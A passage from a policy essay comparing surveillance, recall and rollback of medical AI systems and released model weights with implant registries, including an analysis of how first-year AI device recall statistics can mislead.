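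This plan's weakness is its definition of unpredictability. A program that always gives the same output for the same input can still become less accurate through drift, as the sepsis programs did in 2020. Repeating the original tests would not reveal this. Coleman and Pencina would let hospitals add their own cases, which would help, but only for devices that qualify for surveillance.

Choosing in advance which devices to watch is also risky. The 3M Capital hip would have seemed unlikely to need special surveillance, since its maker regarded it as a slightly altered Charnley. A better compromise would be to count uses and obvious failures for every medical AI device, which software can do cheaply, and save expert checks for the most dangerous ones.

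Participation in the shared registry would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join because early warnings can spare them lawsuits and damage to their reputation. But a company may fear that its records of failures will help the people suing it. Joint replacement surgeons in Australia also report voluntarily, but the law protects information that identifies them, and few of them have a product to defend.

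### Recall and rollback

When a manufacturer recalls an implant, hospitals can clear their shelves, but the implants already in patients stay there. Each patient and surgeon must then decide whether another operation would do more good than harm. AI systems vary much more in how easily someone can withdraw them:

| Product | Who can stop its use | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | The manufacturer or regulator can stop sales | Implants in patients |
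| AI system hosted by its developer | The developer, for everyone at once | Harm from past answers and decisions |
| Program installed in a hospital | The hospital, or the developer if it controls updates | Past harm, and copies at hospitals that do not act |
| Downloaded model weights | Each person who has a copy | Past harm, copies and modified versions |

The developer of a hosted system can return everyone to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day. No implant maker can do anything comparable. So if the developer acts on a late warning about a hosted system, people need not remain exposed for years.

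A rollback does not reverse what the system has already done. If a faulty update led a bank to refuse loans to 500 creditworthy applicants, they remain without loans until the bank finds them and reconsiders. A hospital would have to find the patients whose scans a faulty version had misread. Both would need a record of which version handled which case, much as the British registry needed a list of components to trace patients with the NexGen knee. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short, because if a fault takes a year to discover, the logs for some of the people affected may no longer exist.

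The earlier version may also have faults, including some that the update had fixed. Developers therefore need to keep old versions and the evidence about them. Some users may also have no good alternative while a system is off. If a hospital has reorganised its work around a program that sorts urgent scans, switching it off could delay diagnoses unless staff can still sort the scans themselves.

The developer can usually act fastest, but it has the most to lose by admitting a fault. Hospitals and banks can protect themselves by no longer using the system, without waiting for the developer or a regulator. Under the AI Act, authorities can require a company to withdraw or disable a high-risk system once the relevant rules apply. As with the ASR hip, countries may decide separately, so a system stopped in one country could keep running in another.

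Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a warning and remove the original file, but cannot delete the copies. The developer may not know who has them, whereas 3M knew which hospitals had bought its hips. People may also have modified the weights and passed them on under new names.

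A registry could still help by telling hospitals and companies which models to stop using, and most would have good reason to listen. It could do little about people who wanted to keep using a dangerous model. Developers therefore need stronger evidence of safety before releasing weights than before updating a hosted system. They could first offer the model as a hosted service and release the weights only after studying its use, much as the Beyond Compliance scheme introduces new implants gradually. Even then, some faults would appear only after people had modified the model.

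### Recalls in the first year

Price cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that 43.4% of recalls of AI medical devices came within a year of clearance, the FDA's usual permission to sell a device. Common reasons for AI device recalls included software malfunctions, poor fit with clinical work, and worse performance than during development. Many faults evidently get past the review before sale and come to light soon afterwards. This is a good reason to begin monitoring on the first day of use, and makes reports that arrive six months late look especially inadequate.

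The 43% is a share of recalls, so it does not measure how many AI devices fail in their first year. The earlier study found that only 5.8% of devices cleared up to July 2023 had been recalled. In the United States, a recall can also be a correction, such as a software update, after which hospitals keep using the device.

The figure also does not prove that the first year is the riskiest. Companies have released more AI devices each year, so many have not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. Suppose the FDA cleared 100 devices five years ago, 150 four years ago, 200 three years ago, 250 two years ago and 300 one year ago. Together they have spent 2,500 years on the market, and 1,000 of those were first years. If every device had the same chance of a recall in every year, 40% of recalls would still come in the first year.

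To test whether the risk of recall falls with time, researchers would need to divide the number of recalls in each year after clearance by the number of devices that had been on the market that long. They would also need to know when hospitals started using each device, since some may not have a customer until months after clearance. Comparing the results with those for devices without AI would then show whether early recalls are specific to AI or common among new medical products.
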